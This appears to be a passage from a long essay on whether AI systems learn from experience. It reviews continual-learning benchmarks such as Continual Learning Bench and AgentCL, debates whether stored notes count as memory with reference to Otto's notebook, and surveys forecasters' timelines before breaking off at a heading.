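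Biderman says a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, though he gives no measurements. Lin argues that only knowledge in the weights lets a model make connections nobody has asked it to search for. The hypernetwork results partly support her, since the adapter helped most when the search had failed. But a model with all its notes in the window can make such connections too, so "only" is too strong. Both founders expect to keep using stored text. Biderman admits that nobody knows yet what belongs in the weights, and that facts that change often are hard to put there.

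Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network so that the network can keep learning. This mainly addresses loss of plasticity, and fixing that would not by itself protect old knowledge.

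Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data a big mistake and want agents to learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far too complex for any fixed model, so an agent has to keep correcting itself. That is a good reason to want continual learning, but the language-model experiments do not support their view of synthetic data. O'Neill and colleagues used generated examples to get their improvement from 1% to 46%, and SEAL and Cortex also depend on them.

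The founders of both companies have a commercial interest in these claims. They also differ on how much work remains. Biderman expects continual learning to need research breakthroughs. Lin said the proof would be an AI intern that got better as people taught it over time, and that everybody was still waiting to see one.

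## Integration into skill: whether experience makes the system better at its work

To test whether experience has made an AI assistant better at its work, researchers have to compare it with a copy that has the same model, software and tasks but none of that experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison across six kinds of work. Other researchers have since tried similar tests on newer models.

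### Why recall and high scores are not enough

LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly test whether a system remembers what somebody said, not whether remembering it improves later work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system has not necessarily learned just because it retrieves the correct record or scores higher on a single task. The improvement also has to last through delays and other work, adapt when the world changes, and carry over to new situations.

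High scores can also be misleading. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) compares a system that starts strong and stays level with one that starts weak and improves. The first may earn more points over the whole series even though it didn't improve with experience. Rising scores don't prove that a system learned from experience either, because the later tasks may be easier.

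A tester also can't just put existing exam questions in a row. A useful series needs something that a system can discover in early tasks and use in later ones, and that the model could not have learned in pretraining. Asawa gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Solving the third problem does little to help with the fourth, so a system that forgot everything in between would do about as well.

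### Six jobs with something to discover

The benchmark contains 301 problems in six series. Each series has a hidden structure that its problems share, and conditions change along the way.

| Series | Problems | What there is to learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40 questions | Where the data is and what format it has | A migration halfway through |
| Code fixes | 19 bugs | Where the important code is and how to test it | A different program after the ninth bug |
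| Radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | More transmitters become active |
| Patient survival | 20 reports | What predicts survival from a fictional disease | A new study after every four reports |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | New opponents, some of whom return |
| Furniture sales | 12 forecasts | How fast sales of each type of product grow | The store whose sales the agent can see |

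At least two of the researchers reviewed each series, and then two or three experts in the field reviewed it. The experts judged whether the work was realistic, whether early discoveries would help later, and whether any improvement would be large enough to measure. Each expert spent about two hours on a round of review, and the researchers revised the tasks in response.

In the database series, an agent answers questions about 150,000 products and their reviews on Amazon. The table and column names are cryptic. For example, the table "g2_reviews" contains reviews of electronics, and its column "vrf" records whether the reviewer's purchase was verified. Prices of electronics are in cents, while prices in the other two product groups are in dollars. The agent has to find all this out by querying the database, with at most 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct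 one earns

reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

In one question, the agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that remembers the table and column needs only one query and scores 0.93. An agent without that memory has to find them first, so it might need three queries and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes as it might after a company moved to a new system. A new column gives updated prices for electronics, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier can run its usual query without any error and get an outdated price. Review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the entries in the old column disappear.

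This is harder than recalling a fact, because the agent has to apply what it learned to a new question. It is still much easier than Nadia's order from a school, since the agent works with the same products throughout.

### Measuring the gain

Asawa and colleagues calculate the gain separately for each problem. A hard problem lowers the reward both with experience and from a fresh start, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the system's headroom, which is the distance between its average when starting fresh and the maximum:

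normalized gain = (average with experience − average fresh) / (maximum − average fresh)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. A system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Another that goes from 0.70 to 0.73 gains 0.03 out of a possible 0.30, or 10%. An employer would probably choose the second system because its work is better, but the first benefits more from experience.

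In the database series, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.21 when it started fresh and 0.55 with experience. It captured 44% of its headroom, the most of any system in that series.

A system can also show a large gain and still perform badly. In the patient-survival series, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all the systems and the lowest score. Even with its notes, it did worse than it would have by predicting the current study's average survival rate for every group of patients. Its gain was large only because its predictions without notes were even worse.

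### What the systems gained

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory, all but one of them five times per series. The simplest kind of memory kept the full history in the context window. With a notepad, the model instead wrote and updated its own notes. The table shows the normalized gain for five of the combinations, with the figures for each series calculated from the published rewards.

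| Series | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 25% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Code fixes | 23% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Radio signals | 24% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Patient survival | 7% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Furniture sales | 71% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
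| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average gain of all 12 systems. The same model with a notepad gained less, mainly because of poker. Its winnings over 120 hands were 317 times the standard opening bet without experience, but only 115 times with its notes. The ACE playbook was the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $30 for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history.

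The averages depend heavily on furniture sales. Without that series, the leading system's average gain would be 16%. Each forecast comes with only one year of sales from one store, and the files from earlier forecasts are no longer available. An agent that keeps its earlier work can fit its forecast to several years of data from several stores, so some of the gain presumably comes from having more data rather than from better forecasting skill.

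Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse than simply keeping the history. This is true of ACE and mostly true of the notepads, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts facts and searches them, gained as much on average as the full history and cost the same. It also had the largest gain of any system on code fixes.

Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, runs a leaderboard called *Continual Learning Bench* that lists somewhat different figures. GPT-5.4 with Mem0 has a gain of 22.4% and a reward of 14.8%, while GPT-5.4 with its full history has 18.9% for both. The Mem0 setup gained more but finished lower because GPT-5.4 did worse with Mem0 than without it when starting fresh. Which setup ranks higher therefore depends on whether the tester cares more about improvement or about the quality of the work.

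The difference in gain may also be due to chance. The reported margins of error are about 6 percentage points for Mem0 and 9 for the full history. These are probably too small, because Asawa and colleagues ran each system from a fresh start only once per series, and the margins cover only the variation between runs with experience.

Even an ideal learner would fall well short of full marks, so an average gain of 25.4% doesn't mean that the best system learned only a quarter of what it could have. Full marks in the database series require answering every question without a single query, which is impossible for a question such as the number of verified purchases. Full marks for radio signals require the agent to list, from the first scan, transmitters that stay almost silent until scan 61. A human baseline would show how much improvement is realistic, and Snorkel AI is working on one for some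 of the tasks.

It is also unclear whether keeping the full history would still work best in a longer job. Asawa describes the series as medium in length and says they may have been too short to expose the method's limits. Asawa doesn't expect the method to solve continual learning and favors methods that change the weights, which the benchmark has not yet tested.

### How experience led agents astray

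Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. An agent that misreads the format of a price in the first question can repeat the mistake many times. Nadia would have a similar problem if she decided in her first week that a client disliked phone calls and never checked.

Other agents changed their minds too easily. In the furniture series, one received a score of 0.945 and decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It lowered its next forecast to about 230 a year for five years. The score then fell slightly, to 0.936, so it concluded that the forecast was now too low and had sales rise from 321 to 580. It could have chosen something in between, but after the second score it seemed to disregard what it had concluded from the first. The agent was also guessing, because a single score for 75 forecasts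 does not show which were wrong.

A system can have relevant information in its notes and fail to apply it. In the patient-survival series, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the information that defined 28 of them, but earlier studies contained relevant evidence and the agent had kept notes on them. It treated the 28 groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate. Its reward was 0.005, almost exactly what it would have received by using the study's average for everyone.

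To separate these problems, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems, when the agent has had some feedback under the new conditions. Experience helped ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history once they had seen the new conditions, but they showed almost no gain in stability.

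*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports later runs on the same benchmark in which five methods, including Mem0 and ACE, had negative stability on average, meaning that right after a change they did worse than if they had remembered nothing. The paper's own method, ReHarness, corrects old lessons using new experience, and it had the best average stability. This supports the idea that an agent needs to revise its memory as well as add to it, although ReHarness's own developers made the comparison.

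### When earlier work is part of later work

A benchmark can also fail to detect learning because its tasks have too little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two kinds of task series. The researchers design compositional series so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. They assemble naive series without ensuring any such connection.

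In Nadia's job, a compositional series might be a customs form, a delivery to a building with a narrow elevator, and then an imported order for that building. An employee who had learned from the first two tasks should have an advantage on the third. If the third task were a refund for a broken lamp, a tester would learn little about the employee's memory.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) lists AgentCL's three measures as plasticity, stability of experience reuse, and generalization. They roughly correspond to learning from new tasks, continuing to benefit from that learning, and doing better on tasks outside the series. Generalization comes closest to measuring integration into skill.

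Shu and colleagues tested memory systems on programming, online research and language reasoning, without changing the models' weights. The systems differed clearly in how well they learned in the compositional series, but barely differed in the naive series. On held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. So a system that reuses a customs form well may be no better at handling an unfamiliar kind of order.

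### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, the newest model on the Snorkel AI leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench was Claude Opus 4.7, although the same page listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other tests. A stronger model might use its experience better, or it might gain less because it already does well from a fresh start.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Agents worked through nine series of three to five small machine-learning projects, such as forecasting traffic. An agent had 30 minutes per project to write and test programs, and could submit any number of solutions but had to choose one at the end. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files from earlier projects, while another started every project fresh.

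The researchers measured the agent's final result on hidden data and how quickly it found good solutions. For the second measure, they averaged the agent's best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. Suppose two agents each score 80 points with their first solution and never improve on it. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 15, their averages are 80 × 25/30 ≈ 67 and 80 × 15/30 = 40.

| Agent's model | Final score, starting fresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in average score over time |
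|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly finished with better ones. On average, the agents with experience were ahead by 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

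Most of the benefit of experience came at the start. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first valid solution about nine minutes earlier with experience. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the number of solutions and for the timing and quality of the first one, experience no longer gave any of the agents an advantage. It had given them a head start but had not made them better at improving a solution.

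A head start is valuable to an employer who pays for every hour, and the benefit was larger when time was short. But Patel complained that the quality of his tools' work stayed at five out of ten, and reaching the same quality sooner does not fix that. The two strongest models finished slightly lower with experience than without it, though the differences are small and the researchers made the comparison only once for each model except GPT-5.6-Sol.

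Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of an agent's notes mattered. Before each project in a forecasting series, a fresh agent received cards with lessons from earlier projects, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For three of the four models, relevant cards led to better first solutions than unrelated cards but lower average scores over time. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. Some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general advice or from the prompt itself, and researchers who only compared agents with and without notes would mistake it for learning from the earlier projects.

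### Tests that resemble a job

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent has to pass in order. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design. In later levels, the engineer uses that list to explain a faulty counter, repair the design, check its security and write a notice for customers.

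Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of all levels when it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. It passed the first level in 86% of the tasks and all five levels in 23%. Some decline is inevitable because an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Among the tasks in which it reached a given level, the agent passed level two in 66%, level three in 69%, level four in 85% and level five in 70%, so its pass rate did not fall steadily. These rates don't show learning either, because the tasks in which it reached later levels were probably easier for it.

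The exam also did not include a comparison with agents that forgot everything between tasks, so the 47.7% score does not show whether experience improved the agent's performance. A leading agent still fails at many long assignments, but that could be because the work is hard rather than because the agent learns badly.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) compares an agent with and without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the same 97 tasks four times. Without memory, its results stayed about the same. When it kept instructions from feedback, the number of tasks it solved rose from 26 on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth, and it solved 28 tasks that it never solved without memory. This is a large improvement with no change to the model's weights. But because the agent was repeating the same tasks, the result does not show that it would do better on different ones.

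Memory can still help agents over a longer simulated job. *SCLATE* (2026) ran agents through 30 simulated workdays, using ten models. For every model, each memory setup did better than the same software without memory. However, adding a separate memory system to the software's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

Evidence from a real workplace would need the same comparison with a fresh start. Suppose an AI order coordinator made half as many mistakes after six months at a firm. Some of that improvement might have come from a better model released in the meantime, or from employees learning to give clearer instructions. To find out how much the coordinator's experience contributed, the firm could run the current model on the same new orders with and without its memory.

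### Learning within a session

Models have improved much more clearly at learning something new within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. ARC Prize verified the results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

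The model cannot get such a score by recalling facts from pretraining, because it has to work out how each environment behaves. Today's models can therefore do at least some learning from experience. But Asawa and colleagues classify ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning a skill within one environment. It doesn't test whether the model would still have the skill a month later, or whether mastering 50 environments would help with the next one. The difference between 70.3% and 100% is between two kinds of software, so it doesn't measure a gain from past experience.

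The best system on Continual Learning Bench also learned in what was effectively one long session, because its whole history stayed in the context window. The software could save that history and reload it a month later, but the benchmark did not include such a delay.

ARC-AGI-3 could be adapted to test lasting skill. A tester would let one copy of a model practice on many environments, wait four weeks while it did other work, and then compare it with a fresh copy on new environments. The new environments would have to be harder, since a model that already scores 100% from a fresh start cannot show a gain.

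## Whether memory has to be inside the model

In these tests, nearly all the agents that benefited from experience stored it as text, and their weights did not change. On a strict view, such an agent has only a substitute for long-term memory. On a functional view, it has long-term memory if the whole system, including the software and stored text, can do what memory does.

### How GPT-5 scored zero

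*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) states the strict view most exactly. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, and scores AI systems on ten abilities worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored 0 out of 10 on long-term memory storage.

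Storage here means acquiring, consolidating and keeping new information from recent experience. The test divides it into associative memory (linking unrelated things), meaningful memory (keeping the gist) and verbatim memory (exact recall).

| Kind | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Link words, pictures and sounds | 2 | Name a person from the sound of their voice |
| Associative | Follow a user's preferences | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
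| Associative | Carry out a named procedure | 1 | Clean a dataset by steps the user taught earlier |
| Meaningful | Recall a story | 1 | Explain the plot of a 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Recall a film | 1 | Explain the characters' motives |
| Meaningful | Recall events in context | 1 | Work out which of two subjects the user raised first |
| Verbatim | Repeat a short text | 1 | Reproduce a limerick or phone number |
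| Verbatim | Recall a set | 1 | List 10 to 20 words, with at least 90% precision and recall |
| Verbatim | Redraw a design | 1 | Reproduce a labeled circuit diagram |

The system has 48 hours' worth of other experiences between learning and testing in most tasks, and a week's worth in some. The questions must come in a new session, so that the context window can't supply the answers, and the tester must disable external tools such as internet search.

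A model with frozen weights could hardly score above zero under these rules. In a new session, with no tools and nothing from the old session in its context window, it has no access to the limerick. A much more capable model with frozen weights would fail for the same reason.

### The argument about contortions

Developers can get around the missing ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Their argument about memory runs roughly as follows:

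1. Models cannot continually learn, so they have to take in their context again in every interaction.
2. Developers compensate with long context windows, into which they may load a whole codebase, and with retrieval stores.
3. Long contexts are inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.
4. Retrieval hides two weaknesses, which are unreliable access to the knowledge in the weights and the lack of a lasting, updatable store of the system's own experience.
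5. Looking up facts in a database is no substitute for the integrated memory that learning and personalization require.
6. Success with these methods therefore doesn't show that a system has long-term memory, and people who think it does may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

The claim about long contexts is partly out of date. GPT-6 Astra can find a requested passage almost anywhere in about ten working days of text, though months of work still don't fit in its context. The claim that systems lack a memory store they can update is also out of date, because ChatGPT now has a background process that saves and revises details from private conversations.

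So the argument now depends mostly on step 5. The Locomo-Plus results support that step, since recall fell sharply when a question depended on a connection nobody had stated. But those results came from particular systems and don't show that stored text can never support such connections.

Expense is also a weak reason to deny that a system has an ability. Critics point out that models often use their skill at writing to make up for weakness at logic, by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that allows this and did not treat it as a contortion. If they count written reasoning as part of the model's thinking, they need a further reason to exclude written notes from its memory.

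They also suggest that real long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights. But an adapter can be a separate file, which software can unload as easily as it can remove a page of notes. The main difference is that an adapter changes how the model processes every token, while a note adds text to the model's input.

### The case for judging the whole system

People who use ChatGPT deal with a model, the software around it and a store of text, all at once. Critics of the strict test think that disabling parts of an AI system is a mistake, like separating the wolf-like animals in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* before examining them. Four or five of these animals form a pack that thinks as one person, but each alone is only about as clever as a wolf, so an examiner who separated them would no longer have a person to examine.

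It would still be a mistake to credit the model with what the whole system does. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, uses the example of a model that does arithmetic reliably only with a calculator attached. Someone who wants a mathematics tutor needs to know whether the model alone or the model with the calculator gets the sums right. Similarly, ChatGPT may remember a user's allergy even though the underlying model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not.

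Supporters of the functional view also make the practical argument that better notes and longer contexts could bring most of the benefit of continual learning without any breakthrough. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so they depend on long-term memory for almost anything complicated. A model can take in a million tokens and read them far faster than a person could, so consulting its notes may be closer to human recall than to human reading. Each new model can also use the old notes.

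Some supporters add that if the time between model releases shrank from months to an hour, the result would be indistinguishable from continual learning. That would be true only if each new model learned from records of the previous model's work, which firms usually keep private.

The main rejoinder is that an expert differs from a novice with good notes. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) describes an explanation by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, in which an expert keeps a few cues in short-term memory, each giving quick access to a large, organized structure in long-term memory. Blindfolded chess grandmasters can track up to thirty games this way. A novice with a written record of all thirty would know where every piece stood but still wouldn't see a good move.

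The rejoinder is only partly convincing for a language model, because pretraining has already made it something of an expert in many fields. Its notes may need to add only local facts, such as a hotel's delivery hours. Notes are less likely to be enough for skills that pretraining didn't cover and that nobody can easily write down.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before AI assistants existed. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

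Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the written address guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. Replying that only her information is in the head would assume that beliefs have to be in the head, which is the point in dispute. Access to both the notebook and the memory is sometimes interrupted, such as when Otto is in the shower or Inga is asleep.

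They list four features that make the notebook count:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether the last is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief subliminally.

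Product memory has these features to varying degrees. The software can easily reach the information, but ChatGPT doesn't always use it when it should. Models readily accept stored information, and the OP-Bench tests showed that they sometimes accept it too readily. Conscious acceptance is the most doubtful feature, because a background process writes many of the notes and nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything.

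Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) later applied the idea to a language model in *ChatGPT, extended*. They gave a GPT-3.5 model a retrieval store containing 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. They concluded that the store was not to the model what the notebook is to Otto.

One difficulty was that the model already knew some of Clark's work from pretraining, while Otto has no other record of the address. Smart and colleagues don't think this matters as long as the model uses what it retrieves. Someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper is still using the paper, even if she could do it in her head. The difficulty also wouldn't arise with unpublished material, such as most facts about a user.

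The other difficulty was that Digital Andy never searched the store itself. A separate app ran the search and put the results in the prompt, whereas Otto opens the notebook himself. By this standard, Claude is closer to Otto than ChatGPT is, because Claude can search old conversations and update its own entries, while software around ChatGPT determines when stored information would help. But it seems odd to make so much depend on what starts the search. When the beach bar placed its order, Nadia remembered the rusting chairs without deciding to.

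### Objections to counting the notebook

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Clark commits a fallacy when he infers that a notebook is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that it is closely connected to the thinker. They point out that the neurons leading to a muscle are closely connected to it but are not part of it.

They think that whether a process counts as thought should depend on what kind of process it is. They argue that thoughts must involve some content that doesn't depend on convention, while the words "53rd Street" in a notebook get their meaning only from social convention. They also argue from current evidence that brains process information differently from notebooks and electronic devices. They accept that this finding could turn out to be wrong and that thinking outside a brain is possible in principle.

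The charge of fallacy is a good objection to the claim that a model remembers whatever is in its store. It has less force against the claim that an assistant remembers it, because the company built the assistant from a model, software and a store. The critics' own account of thought doesn't help much in choosing between notes and weights, since a strict reading might exclude both.

Rupert offers a more testable objection. In one kind of experiment, people memorize the names of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that everyone has divorced and remarried, so John is now married to Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly because the old ones interfere. Someone who wrote the new pairs on a notepad would get them right immediately. Rupert concludes that a science of memory gains little by treating the notepad and human memory as the same kind of thing,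 and that people can depend heavily on notepads without the notepads being part of their minds.

By this test, a neural network's weights resemble human memory more than notes do. The network that learned a second list of word pairs also suffered from interference, much more severely than people do. A retrieval store falls in between, because it records a new pair at once but may later return the old one. But interference is a defect in an AI system, and a system that remembered better than people do would fail a milestone that required it.

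Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects to the other half of the comparison, the story's assumption that Inga's memory is a sort of notebook. Remembering may be better understood as an activity than as stored information. If so, an assistant could have a perfect record of every late delivery and still be poor at remembering, because it failed to connect the deliveries with public holidays.

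### A perfect diary and an empty store

Suppose a man with H.M.'s amnesia did Nadia's job with the help of a perfect diary. Epoch AI estimates that a working year comes to 25 million tokens, or about 19 million words. Reading a year of the diary at 250 words a minute would take him about 1,250 hours, so he would have to rely on an index. He could look up a hotel's delivery hours, but he wouldn't see a warning about rust unless he thought to look for one.

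A doctor would still diagnose the man with amnesia, however good his diary's index was, but his employer might be satisfied with his work. Both would be right, because only the employer is judging him together with his diary. Unlike an assistant with frozen weights, he might also get better with practice at parts of the job that the diary couldn't describe, as H.M. did at mirror drawing.

If someone switches off an assistant's external store after six months, the assistant immediately forgets its user, but this doesn't prove that it never had a memory. H.M.'s memory failed when he lost his hippocampus, and nobody concludes that the hippocampus had played no part in it. As Clark and Chalmers note, a system gets worse at its task whether it loses an external component or part of a brain. An assistant that kept its experience in an adapter would forget just as quickly if someone unloaded the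 adapter.

Switching off the store, like deleting the notes, can still show whether an improvement is in the weights. There is no reason to expect any improvement in current products to remain once the store is off.

### The same test with memory on

Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their only example of an external tool in the memory test, so a grader has to decide whether product memory also counts as an external tool. The 2026 assistants still score zero if it does, but would almost certainly score above zero if it doesn't.

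Six of the ten points are mainly for remembering text. An assistant that can search old conversations should be able to recall a story's plot, tell which subject came up first and repeat a limerick. One that has only a summary would probably lose the limerick. The software would also have to recover procedures and word lists in full. An assistant would probably earn the point for preferences, but it has to follow them consistently, and ChatGPT scored 71.3% on OpenAI's own test of this. In one example, the assistant has to use the person's new weight in a calculation. Claude might fail this with its default settings because it doesn't store health information.

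The other four points depend on voices, faces, films and diagrams. These points are doubtful because the companies describe their products' memories mostly as text. A total between 3 and 6 out of 10 seems plausible, estimated from what the products can do rather than measured.

A developer could probably raise the score much further with ordinary engineering, such as saving images and recordings as well as text. The delays aren't much of an obstacle, because even a week of text, about 700,000 tokens, would fit in the new session's window.

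Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably deny that this was the memory they had in mind, but all nine tasks ask the system to recall or apply something it has already encountered. None tests whether six months of orders would help the system with its first order from a school. With tools banned, the test mainly shows whether new information has reached the weights, and with tools allowed, mainly whether the system can recall it. Neither version measures whether the system has integrated that information into its skills.

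### What each side should expect

The two sides agree about what happens when someone turns off a store, but they should predict different results when an assistant keeps its store and works for a long time. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that workarounds are brittle and don't scale, the gain from notes should level off, and a system that trains its weights should overtake one that doesn't. If the functional view is right, the gain should keep growing as models get better at writing and using notes.

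An experiment could test this by giving two copies of a model the same six months of work and the same computing budget. One would keep notes, and the other would train an adapter and lose access to its records. Each month, the researchers would test both copies on unfamiliar tasks and compare them with a fresh copy. At the end, they could give the notes to a newer model, which should benefit from them at least as much as the old one did if the functional view is right, but should gain the facts and little of the skill if the strict view is right.

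The evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the advantage of training over text nearly disappeared in the largest model, which favors the functional view. But the hypernetwork's adapter still helped when the model already had the right passage in its window. Both experiments tested answers to questions about past conversations rather than skill. The series of machine-learning projects was too short to show whether the gain would level off over months of work.

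## How forecasters have read memory releases

Several forecasters have estimated when AI will learn from experience as people do. They disagree partly about memory itself and partly about whether AI can speed up AI research before it has long-term memory. In 2026, evidence about AI research changed their published estimates much more than any memory feature did.

### Forecasts up to mid-2025

In 2024, the year ChatGPT began saving notes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2025 that models still lacked several abilities, including long-term memory. But he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, so he presumably expected someone to solve the memory problem in that time.

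The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described how that might happen in AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, companies update their models every month, then every week, then every day, and more and more of the training data comes from real work. During 2027, something closer to human learning replaces this makeshift method, because by then AI has greatly accelerated AI research.

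In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected the opposite order. He thought AI would have to learn on the job before it could transform the economy. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn this way by 2032, reasoning that seven years is a long time in this field, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email.

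He expected a "broken early version" of continual learning to come first, rather than a company announcing one day that it had solved the problem, because companies have good reason to release improvements quickly. Anyone who agreed with him would have had little reason to change their mind when an early version appeared.

An AI 2027 author replied that his only serious disagreement with Patel was over learning on the job, which he gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI that could write software better than people to speed up progress so much that an innovation otherwise due in 2032 might arrive in 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, like Patel, expected dramatic change around 2032, but he thought companies would probably automate AI research completely before any model learned on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

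### Company leaders and skeptics in late 2025

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. In an interview that month, he suggested training a model to learn from its context window, or updating its weights while it reads. He gave no date, but his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, his prediction looks wrong, unless better note-taking counts as a solution.

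Andrej Karpathy said in October that AGI was about a decade away and that the industry was making too many overconfident predictions. Transformer also reports that he thought continual learning was only "three or four or five" big papers from being solved. The two estimates are compatible because AGI may need much more than continual learning.

Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition of AGI on which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, answered Karpathy that month. He and Hiscott sorted the missing abilities by how big an advance each needed. They expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly all of them, including weaknesses in vision and the tendency to make up facts. For memory they expected to need a "standard breakthrough", about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, but not a new paradigm on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They were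 also less certain about when memory would be solved than about any other gap.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Storage is worth 10 points out of 100, so a model needs more than half of the storage points to pass 95%, even with full marks on everything else. Khoja must therefore have thought it at least 50% likely that a model would earn that many storage points by the end of 2028. The assistants of 2026 may already have about half of them if graders allow product memory, but they have none if graders ban it.

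OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about memory mainly as something customers wanted. He told Big Technology that no human assistant could remember every word a person had ever said, but that AI would, and called the goal "infinite, perfect memory". He thought the existing version was still crude and compared it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The Daily AI Show's *AI Memory Is Still in Its GPT 2 Era* (2025) takes its title from that comparison. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, so a similar pace would bring a much better memory around the end of 2029, though Altman gave no such date.

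### Patel's case for gradual progress

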